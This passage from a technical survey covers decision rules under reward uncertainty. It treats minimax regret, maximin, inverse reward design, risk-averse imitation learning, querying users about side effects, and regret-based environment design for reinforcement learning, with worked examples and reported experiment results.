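Their algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round, it solves the MDP for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which the resulting policy did worst relative to the expert. The final policy is to pick one of the rounds at random and follow that round's policy throughout. The number of rounds that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 10 features to 1,000 triples the number of rounds. In Abbeel and Ng's bound, the same change raises it more than a hundredfold.

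The best worst-case advantage is never negative, because the agent can copy the expert. It is zero if the expert's policy is optimal for at least one reward function in R, and positive otherwise. Without an expert, the agent can set e to zero, and the rule becomes maximin.

### The demonstrator or the best policy as the benchmark

This rule resembles minimax regret, but it compares the agent with one fixed policy instead of the best policy for each hypothesis. Suppose the demonstrator in the three-policy example always chooses Safe. A negative loss in the table means the policy earns more than the demonstrator.

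| Policy | Loss against Safe, hyp. 1 | Loss against Safe, hyp. 2 | Max loss against Safe | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| A | −7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 5 | −1 | 5 | 12 |
| A with probability 6/11, Safe with 5/11 | −3.82 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 3.18 |

If policies are judged against the demonstrator, the best choice is to copy Safe, because every other policy earns less than Safe under one of the hypotheses. But copying Safe can earn 7 less than the best policy. The minimax-regret mixture is never more than 3.18 below the best policy, but it can earn 2.18 less than the demonstrator.

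Regret equals the loss against the demonstrator plus the demonstrator's own regret. The two rules therefore agree if the demonstrator's regret is the same under every hypothesis. In particular, if the agent builds R by assuming the demonstrator is optimal, copying has zero regret throughout R, so no policy can do better. The choice of benchmark matters when demonstrators make mistakes, or when the agent has to act in situations the demonstration did not cover.

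The fixed benchmark suits a hospital that must not do worse than its current doctors. It is also easier to compute, since a linear program can handle a fixed benchmark even when R is a polytope. But a weak demonstrator makes the guarantee weak. If the demonstrator always chose B, the agent would copy B, which has a maximum regret of 12.

### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. In the paper's example, a robot must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer doesn't think of lava and tests the robot on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava.

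They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true rewards. The probability of writing it is proportional to

exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

where a larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior probability for each possible true reward function. Two reward functions that differ only on lava give the same returns on a map without lava, so the written reward cannot favour one over the other. The value of lava stays as uncertain as it was in the prior.

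The robot draws a sample of reward functions from this posterior and picks the route with the best worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried taking the minimum over the sample once for the whole route, and also separately at each step. The per-step version is more conservative because the worst-case reward function can change from one step to the next. It was also much more reliable at avoiding bad terrain, probably because the sample is small. The per-step version works if each kind of terrain gets a low reward from at least one function in the sample, while the whole-route version needs a single function that gives them all low rewards.

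In the main experiment, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The robot that inferred its reward entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor readings per cell. Both robots did worse when the terrain was first labelled by a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The robot that inferred its reward had a harder inference problem because the labels are a non-linear function of the sensor readings.

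Minimax regret would remove much of this caution. Suppose a route over unfamiliar ground could be worth from 10 less to 10 more than a familiar route. A maximin planner takes the familiar route, while a minimax-regret planner tosses a fair coin to choose between them, as in Savage's even-money bet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that maximin's caution also has a drawback, since their robot would avoid even an unfamiliar pot of gold.

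### Choosing a zero point

Maximin needs a meaningful zero point, which this kind of evidence cannot provide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to each feature in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged. But the constants can change the plan. If there are two actions and the constants make all of the second action's features zero, that action is worth 0 under every reward function. A maximin planner then picks it unless the first action is better under every reward function in the sample. Setting the first action's features to zero instead gives the first action the same advantage.

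The remedy is to subtract a reference value from the return under each sampled reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- the value of the initial state, so that staying put is worth zero
- the return from the average feature values in the training environment
- the logarithm of the sum of exp(return) over all possible routes

The first two are fixed benchmarks, like Syed and Schapire's expert. The third is close to regret, because the sum depends mostly on the best routes. For the returns of Safe, A and B, it is 12.00 under hypothesis 1 and 6.32 under hypothesis 2, compared with best returns of 12 and 6. The largest shortfalls from it are 7.00 for Safe, 5.32 for A and 12.00 for B. A planner restricted to deterministic policies picks A, as it would under minimax regret.

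In their comparison, the average feature values from training worked best. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a route like those it took in training. The result is therefore weak evidence against a regret-like benchmark in less familiar environments. The follow-up *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes similar options, including a worst case per state or per route and a comparison with baseline features.

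### Between the average and the worst case

Maximin over a sample gives a very unlikely reward function as much influence as a likely one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, keep the probabilities and use them to soften the worst case. Their method, BROIL, maximizes

λ × mean(X) + (1 − λ) × CVaR(X)

where X is the policy's return, which is uncertain because the rewards are. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average of X over the worst 1 − α of cases. With 2,000 equally likely reward functions and α = 0.95, it is the average of the 100 lowest returns. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary averaging. Setting λ to 0 and raising α until only the lowest return counts gives maximin over the sample.

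For a finite sample, BROIL is a linear program, because CVaR can be written as

CVaR(X) = max over σ of [ σ − mean(max{0, σ − X}) / (1 − α) ]

and one extra variable with two linear constraints can replace each term max{0, σ − X}.

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Machines pass through four stages of wear, and doing nothing is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive, especially in the later stages. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and α = 0.99, the averaging policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0, the policy always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the second and third. Intermediate values of λ slightly reduced expected return but greatly improved the worst 1% of cases. The linear program scaled well, taking about two minutes on a laptop for a grid with 3,600 states.

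A variant replaces X with the policy's return minus the demonstrator's, r·f − r·e. Brown and colleagues call this baseline regret, although it compares the policy with the demonstrator rather than an optimal policy. They tested both versions on a grid of white and red cells after a single demonstration that stayed on white. With λ = 0 and α = 0.95, the policy optimized for return took a shortcut through a red cell, since white cells might be costly too. The policy optimized for baseline regret avoided all red cells, because a policy that enters one earns less than the demonstrator under reward functions that make red very costly.

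The same linear program could measure true regret. In the three-policy example with even odds and α = ½, CVaR is the worse of the two outcomes. BROIL picks A when λ is above 8/11, whether X is the return or the return minus the best return under each hypothesis. When λ is below 8/11, it picks Safe under the first definition and the minimax-regret mixture under the second. Finding the best returns requires solving one ordinary MDP for each sampled reward function. When the samples come from a demonstration, Brown and colleagues already solve these MDPs to assess how well each reward function explains it, so little extra computation is needed if the agent will act in the same environment.

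*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) adapts BROIL to neural-network policies and continuous movement. The agent runs its current policy, scores each run under every reward hypothesis, and adjusts the network to improve a weighted sum of the scores. With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, a hypothesis among the worst 5% gets six times the weight of an equally likely one outside that group.

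In one test, a simulated robot had to learn from three pairs of ranked demonstrations to collect rubbish in a white area and keep out of the grey areas at its edge. It collected an average of 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 3.4 under the next best method and 1.6 under a method that optimized the mean of the same posterior. Under the mean reward, being in the white area was worth about as much as picking up rubbish, so the robot had little reason to collect any. Many individual hypotheses gave the white area a negative weight, and hedging against them made collecting rubbish more worthwhile than staying put.

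Javed and colleagues report the result for the best value of λ, so a user who must set λ in advance could do worse. They also found that training sometimes became unstable when λ was close to zero, where the worst cases matter most.

### Turning a posterior into a feasible set

A posterior depends on a model of how people make mistakes. Brown and colleagues assume that a demonstrator in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected return, under the true rewards, from taking a in s and then acting optimally. The larger β is, the more often the demonstrator picks the best action.

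Suppose the two hypotheses in the three-policy example start with even odds and the agent sees the demonstrator choose Safe once. Safe earns 0.7 less than the best action under hypothesis 1 and 0.1 less under hypothesis 2. If β is 10, the demonstrator would choose Safe with a probability of about 0.09% under hypothesis 1 and 27% under hypothesis 2, so the probability of hypothesis 1 falls to 0.3% and an averaging planner picks B. If β is 1, the probabilities of choosing Safe are 28% and 36%, so the probability of hypothesis 1 falls only to 43% and the averaging planner picks A. A minimax-regret planner that keeps both hypotheses in R picks the same mixture for either value of β. Its choice does not depend on a guess about β, but it also ignores the evidence from the demonstration.

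A planner can turn a posterior into a feasible set by drawing a sample and treating it as a list of hypotheses. The plan can then depend on the sample size. If hypothesis 1 has a probability of 1%, a sample of 100 misses it 37% of the time, while a sample of 2,000 almost never does. If the sample misses hypothesis 1, the planner picks B, which has a regret of 12 under that hypothesis. If the sample includes it, the planner picks the minimax-regret mixture, which has an expected return of 2.88, compared with 5.94 for B. A larger sample therefore makes the planner more cautious, even though it adds no information about the rewards.

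Another way is to use a credible region, a set that contains the true reward function with a chosen posterior probability, such as 95%. If the max regret over this region is δ, then the loss is at most δ with posterior probability at least 95%. But the loss has no guaranteed limit if the true reward function is outside the region. In this example, a 95% region could leave out hypothesis 1 and lead the planner to choose B.

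A credible region can also be far too cautious when there are many rewards. If 50 rewards are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a ball that contains 95% of the probability has a radius of 8.2 standard deviations. The loss against a fixed rival is a weighted sum of these rewards, so it is also normally distributed. It has only a 5% chance of being more than 1.6 of its own standard deviations above its mean, but its worst case over the ball is 8.2 of them above the mean.

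### Rewards correlated with a proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build a set without a posterior. They assume that the written reward, or proxy, has a correlation of ρ with the true reward on the states and actions that a trusted reference policy visits. They also fix the mean and variance of the true reward under that policy. With both rewards rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a policy's worst-case return per step is

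ρP − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − P²)

where P is the policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its occupancy frequencies are from those of the reference policy. At ρ = 0.9, the two terms have weights of 0.9 and 0.44. At ρ = 0.4, the weights are 0.4 and 0.92, so a less trustworthy proxy keeps the agent closer to the reference policy.

Because the mean is fixed, the reference policy earns the same return under every reward function in the set. Maximin therefore maximizes the worst-case advantage over the reference policy, as Syed and Schapire's rule does, and the choice of zero point does not affect which policy it selects. Maximin still differs from minimax regret because the best achievable return varies across the set.

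In a traffic simulation with ρ = 0.3, the trained policy had a worst-case return of −268, compared with about −51,300 for an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy. Under the simulation's intended reward, which uses a different scale, the earlier method did slightly better, at −689 compared with −750. Both improved on the reference policy's −1,004. The worst-case problem is hard to solve. The reference policy has a worst-case return of 0 by construction, so the maximin value is at least 0, and training must have fallen well short of it at −268.

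The correlation ρ is hard to estimate without some access to the true reward. Liu and colleagues name a minimax-regret approach as a promising next step. For each ρ, regret would be the gap between a policy's worst-case return and the best worst-case return any policy can achieve, and the method would minimize the largest such gap over all ρ. It would not minimize regret over reward functions, because for any given ρ the adversary would still choose the reward function that minimizes the policy's return.

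They also tested a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The starting model scored 15.97 on the true reward. The score rose to 16.12 with training against an ensemble of reward models, to 16.32 with their maximin method, and to 16.51, the highest, with the earlier penalty method.

Computing minimax regret over an ensemble of reward models would require training a separate policy for each model to estimate the highest return achievable under it. If one of these policies scores 2 below the optimum, the computed regret under its reward model is 2 too low. Maximin and comparisons with a demonstrator avoid this problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also avoids it by giving less weight to rewards when several value estimates or simulated annotators disagree.

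### Choosing among several responses

A language model can also generate several responses to a prompt and then choose one. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study this choice when every response is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0). The training data shows which responses to earlier prompts were good.

One rule they consider, pessimism, discards every reward function that contradicts the data or rates every candidate as bad, then scores each candidate by its lowest reward under the remaining functions. This works if the responses have a known order with all the good ones before all the bad ones, because the first candidate in that order is then always good.

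Pessimism fails in another of their examples. Each prompt has two possible responses. The first is guaranteed to be good at every prompt except one, which is unknown, and there the second is guaranteed to be good instead. The response without the guarantee may be good or bad. Any new prompt could be the exception, so the remaining reward functions include one under which only the first response is good and one under which only the second is. Both responses therefore have a minimum reward of 0, and pessimism ranks them equally. Using regret for this one prompt would not help, because the best response is worth 1 under every remaining reward function, which makes minimax regret coincide with maximin.

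The failure comes from taking the minimum separately for each prompt, which allows a different reward function for each one. Under any single reward function, always choosing the first response fails on at most one prompt, and the training data would probably have included that prompt if it were common. A worst-case rule applied to the whole policy would therefore generally choose the first response.

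Hanneke and colleagues use a tournament instead. Their method learns from the data to predict which of two responses is better, compares every pair of candidates and picks the one with the most wins. They prove that, with enough data and candidates, it can choose a good response with any desired probability below 1, provided there is a limit to how many pairs of responses the possible reward functions can rank in every combination. Without such a limit, no method can guarantee this.

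## Questions about side effects, 2018 to 2020

A robot can ask what a designer left out of a reward function instead of guessing. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh use regret to choose what a robot should ask its user. The robot knows the reward for its task but not which side effects the user will accept, and it may interrupt the user once before it acts.

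### Free, locked and unknown features

In their example, a robot must turn off a switch in another room as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. The other routes go through door d1, which is already open, and then through door d2, which the robot has to open. On these routes, the robot can save time by moving box b1 or box b2, or it can go around all the boxes. Only the user knows whether the boxes contain something fragile.

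The model is a factored MDP, which describes each state by a list of features such as the robot's position, the cleanliness of the carpet and the position of each box. The robot may change a free feature, such as its own position, but must never change a locked one. An unknown feature is either free or locked, but the robot doesn't know which, so it treats the feature as locked until the user gives permission.

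A linear program over occupancy frequencies finds the best policy that obeys this rule:

maximize r·f, subject to f in F, and f(s, a) = 0 for every action a in every state s where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value

A policy that satisfies these constraints has no chance of changing a feature without permission, provided the model is right. The constraints also forbid temporary changes, such as opening a door and closing it again.

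Maximin would select the same policy if changing a locked feature carried a large enough penalty, because in the worst case every unknown feature is locked. The minimax-regret policy would approach that policy as the penalty grew. Regret therefore matters here for choosing which question to ask rather than which policy to follow.

### Which features could matter

A dominating policy is the best safe policy for some set of locked features, with all other unknown features free. Dominating policies correspond to the nondominated policies of an IRMDP, with sets of locked features in place of reward functions. A feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it.

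The example has seven unknown features (a carpet, three boxes and three doors), so checking every possible set of locked features would take 128 linear programs. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm starts with nothing locked and finds the best policy. It then tries locking the features that this policy changes, finds the best policy for each new case, and continues until it finds no new features. In the example, it solves five linear programs.

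| Locked features | Best policy | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | π₁: cross the carpet | Carpet |
| Carpet | π₂: move b1 | b1, d2 |
| Carpet, b1 | π₃: move b2 | b2, d2 |
| Carpet, d2 | None exists | – |
| Carpet, b1, b2 | π₄: walk around the boxes | d2 |

The four relevant features have 16 subsets, and a pruning rule removes 11 of them. If the best policy for one set of locked features changes none of the features in a larger set that contains it, that policy is also best for the larger set. For example, π₁ changes only the carpet, so it remains the best policy however many boxes and doors are locked. If no policy exists for one set, none exists for any set that contains it.

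Box b3 and door d3 never appear in the last column. Whatever the answers about the other features, the robot's best policy leaves these two unchanged, so it never needs to ask about them. Leaving them out cannot make the search miss a dominating policy. Suppose a dominating policy is best when a set L is locked, and L includes features that the search never found. The search has already found the policy that is best when only the rest of L is locked. That policy doesn't change the missing features, since otherwise the search would have found them, so it is also best when all of L is locked.

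### Regret between questions

A question names k relevant features, and the user replies "free" or "locked" for each. Let q be the set of features in the question and c the set of unknown features that are really free. After the answer, the robot may change only the features in both sets, q ∩ c. The value of the question is the return of the best policy the robot can then follow:

u(q, c) = highest return of any safe policy that changes no unknown feature outside q ∩ c

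Zhang and colleagues define regret by comparing one question with another of the same size:

PMR(q, q′) = max over c of [ u(q′, c) − u(q, c) ]

MR(q) = max over q′ of PMR(q, q′)

The robot asks the question q with the smallest maximum regret, MR(q). In these formulas, an imaginary adversary chooses a rival question and the user's true preferences to make q compare as badly as possible with the rival.

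Suppose the user has already said that the robot may open d2, so π₄ is safe. Each step has a reward of −1, and π₁ to π₄ take 4, 6, 7 and 10 steps.

| Question | Worst case | Max regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet | Only b1 is free | 4 |
| b1 | Only the carpet is free | 6 |
| b2 | Only the carpet is free | 6 |
| Carpet and b1 | Only b2 is free | 3 |
| Carpet and b2 | Only b1 is free | 4 |
| b1 and b2 | Only the carpet is free | 6 |

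If the robot may ask about only one feature, it should ask about the carpet. If only b1 is free, the answer doesn't help, and the robot takes the ten-step route instead of the six-step route it would have taken had it asked about b1. If it may ask about two features, it should ask about the carpet and b1.

Maximin ranks these questions equally, because whatever the robot asks, the worst answer is that everything is locked, which leaves it with π₄. Averaging can rank them, but it requires a probability that each feature is free. A robot that used averaging and could ask about only one feature would prefer b1 to the carpet if b1 were more than 1.5 times as likely to be free, because permission for b1 saves four steps and permission for the carpet saves six.

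The max regret of a question guarantees less than the max regret of a policy does. Suppose the only shortcut crosses two carpets and the robot may ask about only one. No single answer opens the shortcut, so every question has a max regret of zero, even though permission to cross both might save many steps. If a question has low max regret, no other question of that size would have been much better, but the resulting policy may still be far from the best one the user would allow.

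### Finding the best question

Taken literally, the definition requires a search over every rival question and every set of free features. But freeing a feature outside the rival question can only help q, so the adversary will free only the features that the rival's policy needs. It is therefore enough to search the dominating policies that change at most k unknown features:

MR(q) = max over π′ of [ return of π′ − u(q, features that π′ changes) ]

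The policy π′ that attains this maximum is the adversarial policy for q. Two theorems reduce the number of questions for which the robot has to compute it.

The first allows the search to ignore some relevant features. Suppose a set has at least k features, and for every k-feature question within the set, the adversarial policy changes only features in the set. Then the best question from the set is the best overall. In the example with k = 1, the adversarial policy for the carpet question changes b1, and the one for the b1 question changes the carpet, so these two features are sufficient and the robot can ignore b2.

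The second theorem lets the search skip individual questions. Let π′ be the adversarial policy for a question q. If another question covers no features that π′ changes beyond those q also covers, its max regret is at least as high as q's, because π′ causes at least as much regret under that question. After evaluating the carpet question, for instance, the robot can rule out every one-feature question except the one about b1.

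The resulting algorithm, MMRQ-k, starts with one question and adds to a working set the features that the question's adversarial policy changes. It then evaluates the other k-feature questions in the set, skipping those that the second theorem rules out, and stops when none are left. How much work this avoids depends on the problem. In one of the paper's examples with n carpets, the search for the best two-feature question needs to consider only three of the carpets, while in another it has to evaluate every pair.

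### Comparison with exhaustive search and a greedy rule

The main competing method is Chain of Adversaries, a heuristic that Viappiani and Boutilier developed in 2009 for recommending products. It starts with an empty question, finds the policy that would most improve on what the robot could do after asking that question, and adds the features that this policy changes. It repeats this until the question is full.

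An example with costs from Zhang and colleagues' talk on the paper shows how this can go wrong. A route has two parts. In the first, the robot can cross carpet 1 at no cost, cross carpet 3 at a cost of 10, or avoid both at a cost of 20. In the second, it can cross carpet 2 at no cost or avoid it at a cost of 1. With k = 2, the heuristic picks carpets 1 and 2 because the lowest-cost route crosses them. If carpet 1 is locked and carpet 3 is free, the first part then costs 20 instead of 10, so the max regret is 10. Asking about carpets 1 and 3 has a max regret of 1.

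The experiments used a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. The robot moved north, east or northeast from the bottom-left corner to a switch in the top-right corner. Carpet cells had no penalty and other cells had a random penalty between 0 and 1, so the robot usually preferred to walk on carpets. The left column and top row never had carpets, which guaranteed a safe route. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials and scaled max regret so that the best question scored 0 and a useless one scored 1.

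MMRQ-k found a minimax-regret question in every case, as did exhaustive search. Exhaustive search became much slower as k grew, and running times for it are reported only for k up to 3. Chain of Adversaries was faster than MMRQ-k and often found the best question when k was small, but it did worse as k increased. When k was close to the number of carpets, even random questions did well, because they included most of the carpets. The gap between MMRQ-k and the other methods was largest with ten relevant features and k = 4, which allows 210 possible questions.

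MMRQ-k minimizes this score, so its perfect result confirms the theorems but is weak evidence of how much time the robot saves. In a more informative test, Zhang and colleagues gave each feature a probability p of being free and measured expected regret instead. MMRQ-k still did better than Chain of Adversaries, except when p was very low, where questions rarely help, or close to 1, where the heuristic's optimism helps it.

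The experiments also included doors that the user might let the robot open if it closes them again. Chain of Adversaries used both parts of a two-part question for d2, to find out whether it was locked and whether the robot had to close it afterwards. MMRQ-k selected a question about d2 and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step.

### When no safe policy is known

The robot in the switch example starts without permission to open d2, so it has no safe route. If the user locks every feature in its question, u(q, c) is undefined because there is no safe policy to evaluate. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) therefore replace regret with the aim of minimizing the expected number of questions. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. They also require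 the policy to reach the goal, because standing still would be trivially safe.

Unlike the 2018 method, the new aim requires a probability that each feature is free. Minimizing the worst-case number of questions would avoid the probabilities, but different strategies often have the same worst case. If the robot needs permission for carpet 1 and for either carpet 2 or carpet 3, in the worst case it must ask about all three, whatever order it asks in.

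When the probabilities are known, the order of the questions affects how many are needed on average. Suppose carpet 1 is free with probability 0.5 and the other two with probability 0.6 each. Asking about carpet 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because no more questions are needed if the answer is "locked". The simple rule of asking about the route most likely to be safe starts with carpet 2 or 3 and takes 2.24 questions on average.

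Zhang and colleagues find good questions by treating the task as two covering problems. To prove that no safe policy exists, the robot needs at least one locked feature on every route, here {1, 2} and {1, 3}. To find a safe policy, it needs at least one free feature in every irreducible infeasible set, here {1} and {2, 3}. Locking all the features in such a set blocks every route, but freeing any one of them opens a route.

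Their first heuristic scores a feature by the expected progress on both problems:

score = P(free) × share of remaining blocking sets that contain it + P(locked) × share of remaining routes that contain it

Carpet 1 scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the other two score 0.5 each, so the robot correctly starts with carpet 1. The heuristic can fail when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If carpet 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1 each, a safe route exists only 17% of the time. The heuristic still starts with carpet 1, which takes 2.71 questions on average, while starting with carpets 2 and 3 takes 2.09. A second heuristic corrects this by estimating how many questions remain under each outcome and weighting each estimate by that outcome's probability.

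In 200 random trials per setting, on grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both heuristics needed almost as few questions as the optimal strategy, and the second came slightly closer. With 14 carpets, computing the optimal strategy took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either heuristic took. On a ten-by-ten grid with 40 carpets, where the optimal strategy was infeasible to compute, the second heuristic came closest to a baseline that was given all the answers in advance.

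The two methods can work in sequence. Once the robot has a safe policy, it can use the 2018 method to look for a better one.

### Known models, listed features and reliable answers

A rough search may choose a useless question, but it cannot lead the robot to cause a side effect without permission, because the final linear program depends only on the permissions the user has given. This guarantee does depend on the model. If the model omits that the robot's wheels mark the floor, the robot will mark it without asking. It will also never ask about a cat that is missing from its list of features, even if leaving a door open lets the cat escape.

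Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, object that such a list "increases the burden on the reward designer". Their agent instead gets an extra reward for staying able to complete possible future tasks, such as putting flowers in a vase, which it can't do if it breaks the vase. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, an ordinary agent caused three side effects per episode, while an agent with a neural-network estimate of this reward averaged 1.04. The method needs no feature list or questions, but it gives no guarantee for a particular feature and cannot discover that this user doesn't mind a dirty carpet.

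Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar note in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2021) that both of Zhang and colleagues' methods deal with side effects that are deterministic, irreversible and visible to the robot. If every way of doing the task has a forbidden side effect, the robot stops. Stopping is sensible if the side effect is serious, but not if the user would accept a small one and wants the robot to limit the damage. For example, every road to a self-driving car's destination might have puddles that the car could splash onto pedestrians.

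Both methods also assume that an answer about one feature reveals nothing about any other. If b1 and b2 are always both free or both locked, this assumption is wrong. In the earlier table, the worst case for asking about the carpet and b1 is that only b2 is free, which could not happen here. The robot could infer b2's status from the answer about b1, so the true max regret would be 0 instead of 3. Ignoring such links makes the robot ask more than it needs to, but doesn't make it less safe.

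Wrong answers are more serious, because a mistaken "free" lets the robot cause the harm that the constraints were meant to prevent, while a mistaken "locked" only delays the robot. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the robot choose among several kinds of feedback, such as approvals, corrections and demonstrations, but still assume that the feedback is accurate. Their robot also starts from the opposite default, treating every action as harmless until feedback shows otherwise, so it lacks the 2018 guarantee while learning.

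People may not have a fixed answer for each feature either. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners decided what to permit an AI agent based on the task, its scope, the risk and the environment, and they also cared whether they could undo an action. A user might therefore let a robot move a box for one task but not for another, and recording that permission simply as "free" would then allow more than the user meant.

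## Training neural-network policies to minimize regret, 2020 to 2026

Most of the methods described so far need an explicit model of every state and transition, which nobody can write down for a robot with a camera. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network instead learns a policy by trial and error in a simulator. Since 2020, researchers have used minimax regret to choose which simulated environments the network trains in. They usually treat the reward as known and the environment as unknown.

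### Levels in place of reward hypotheses

The developer supplies a simulator with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Each choice of settings gives a complete environment, which researchers call a level. A policy's regret here is how far it falls short of the best policy for a given level, and the aim is to minimize its largest regret over all levels. This resembles the earlier problem with a list of MDPs that have different transitions, except that the agent can often see which level it is in.

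An agent that sees the whole level can in principle play every level optimally, so the minimax regret is zero. Such a policy also maximizes average and worst-case return. The choice of decision rule still matters for two reasons. Much worse policies can also be optimal under maximin, and training finds only approximately optimal policies, so a policy that is nearly optimal on average can still fail completely on rare levels.

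### Why worst-case return leads to unsolvable levels

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) matched three ways of choosing levels with the three decision rules. Domain randomization draws levels at random, which amounts to averaging with equal weights. A maximin adversary selects levels to minimize the agent's return, while their own method selects them to maximize the agent's regret. They cite Savage, as well as Regan and Boutilier, as predecessors, but note that Regan and Boutilier's analytical methods do not scale to deep learning.

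A maximin adversary can lower the agent's return by walling off the goal. No policy can earn anything on such a level, so if rewards are never negative, the maximin value is zero and every policy achieves it. The network also gets no reward to learn from. Regret on the same level is zero because the best policy also earns nothing, so an adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose it.

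In practice, a maximin adversary can choose tasks that the agent cannot solve. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents to find cheese in mazes. For most training mixes, about 80% of the levels that a maximin adversary collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of random levels with the cheese in a corner. Agents trained with this adversary did badly even on ordinary mazes. In a test by Dennis and colleagues, the adversary applied extra forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The maximin adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training once it could use its full strength, while the regret-based adversary kept the task feasible.

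Dennis and colleagues also prove a result for tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. The gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the range of returns within either class. If some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, minimax regret then selects a policy that does so. In one of their examples, a return of 75 or more is a success:

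| Policy | Returns on five levels | Average return | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75, 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75 | 25 |
| B | 0, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 80 | 100 |

Policies C to F are like B, but each fails on a different level. Averaging with equal weights ranks all five of these policies above A, which always succeeds. Maximin picks A here but chooses badly in another example, where one policy earns 0 on both levels and a second earns 100 and −1. Maximin picks the first because its worst result is 0 rather than −1, although the second succeeds on the only level where success is possible.

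The result does not extend to randomized policies. If the agent picks one of B to F at random, its expected return is 80 on every level and its maximum regret is 20. This mixture is therefore better than A under minimax regret, even though it fails one time in five.

### A second agent as the benchmark

The optimal return on a level is usually unknown. The method of Dennis and colleagues, PAIRED, estimates it by training a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the main one, the protagonist. A third network, the adversary, builds the levels. Each round of training has four steps:

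1. The adversary builds a level.
2. Both agents play it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

If neither agent can solve a level, the regret estimate is zero. Agents get more reward for solving a level faster, so the adversary scores highest with the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder levels, which creates a curriculum.

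The agents can also train on the ordinary reward, since minimizing regret on a given level is the same as maximizing return. Training on reward worked better for learning complex behaviour, probably because the other agent's varying results make the regret estimate noisy.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which neither the protagonist nor the adversary and antagonist, acting together, can improve. Reinforcement learning does not always reach such an equilibrium. In their maze experiments, the adversary placed the start, the goal and up to 50 walls on a 13-by-13 grid, and the agents saw only a five-by-five window. When tested after training on mazes designed by hand, the PAIRED protagonist solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and another difficult maze in 18%. Agents trained against a maximin adversary solved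 them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained with domain randomization solved neither. PAIRED did best, but its protagonist failed in 60% of trials on a solvable labyrinth, so its regret there can still be high.

### Estimates without a second agent

Later methods drop the antagonist. Robust prioritized level replay (Jiang et al., 2021) generates random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores those with the highest estimates for training. ACCEL (Parker-Holder et al., 2022) also makes small random edits to the stored levels.

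*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two common estimates of regret. Maximum Monte Carlo uses the best return the agent has achieved on a level in place of the optimal return. Positive value loss measures how far the agent's rewards exceeded the network's predictions, ignoring cases where they fell short.

In a deterministic environment, the best return found so far cannot exceed the optimum, so Maximum Monte Carlo tends to underestimate regret. A level the agent has never solved gets an estimate of zero, just like an unsolvable one. PAIRED has the same problem when the antagonist also fails. Unlike the exact subproblem of 2009, these estimates give no upper bound on max regret, so the trained policy has no guaranteed δ.

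*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) keeps the minimax-regret objective and aims to estimate regret more accurately. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead scores levels by learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. This score needs no estimate of the optimal return, but a policy trained with it has no minimax-regret guarantee, even at equilibrium.

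### Regret that training cannot remove

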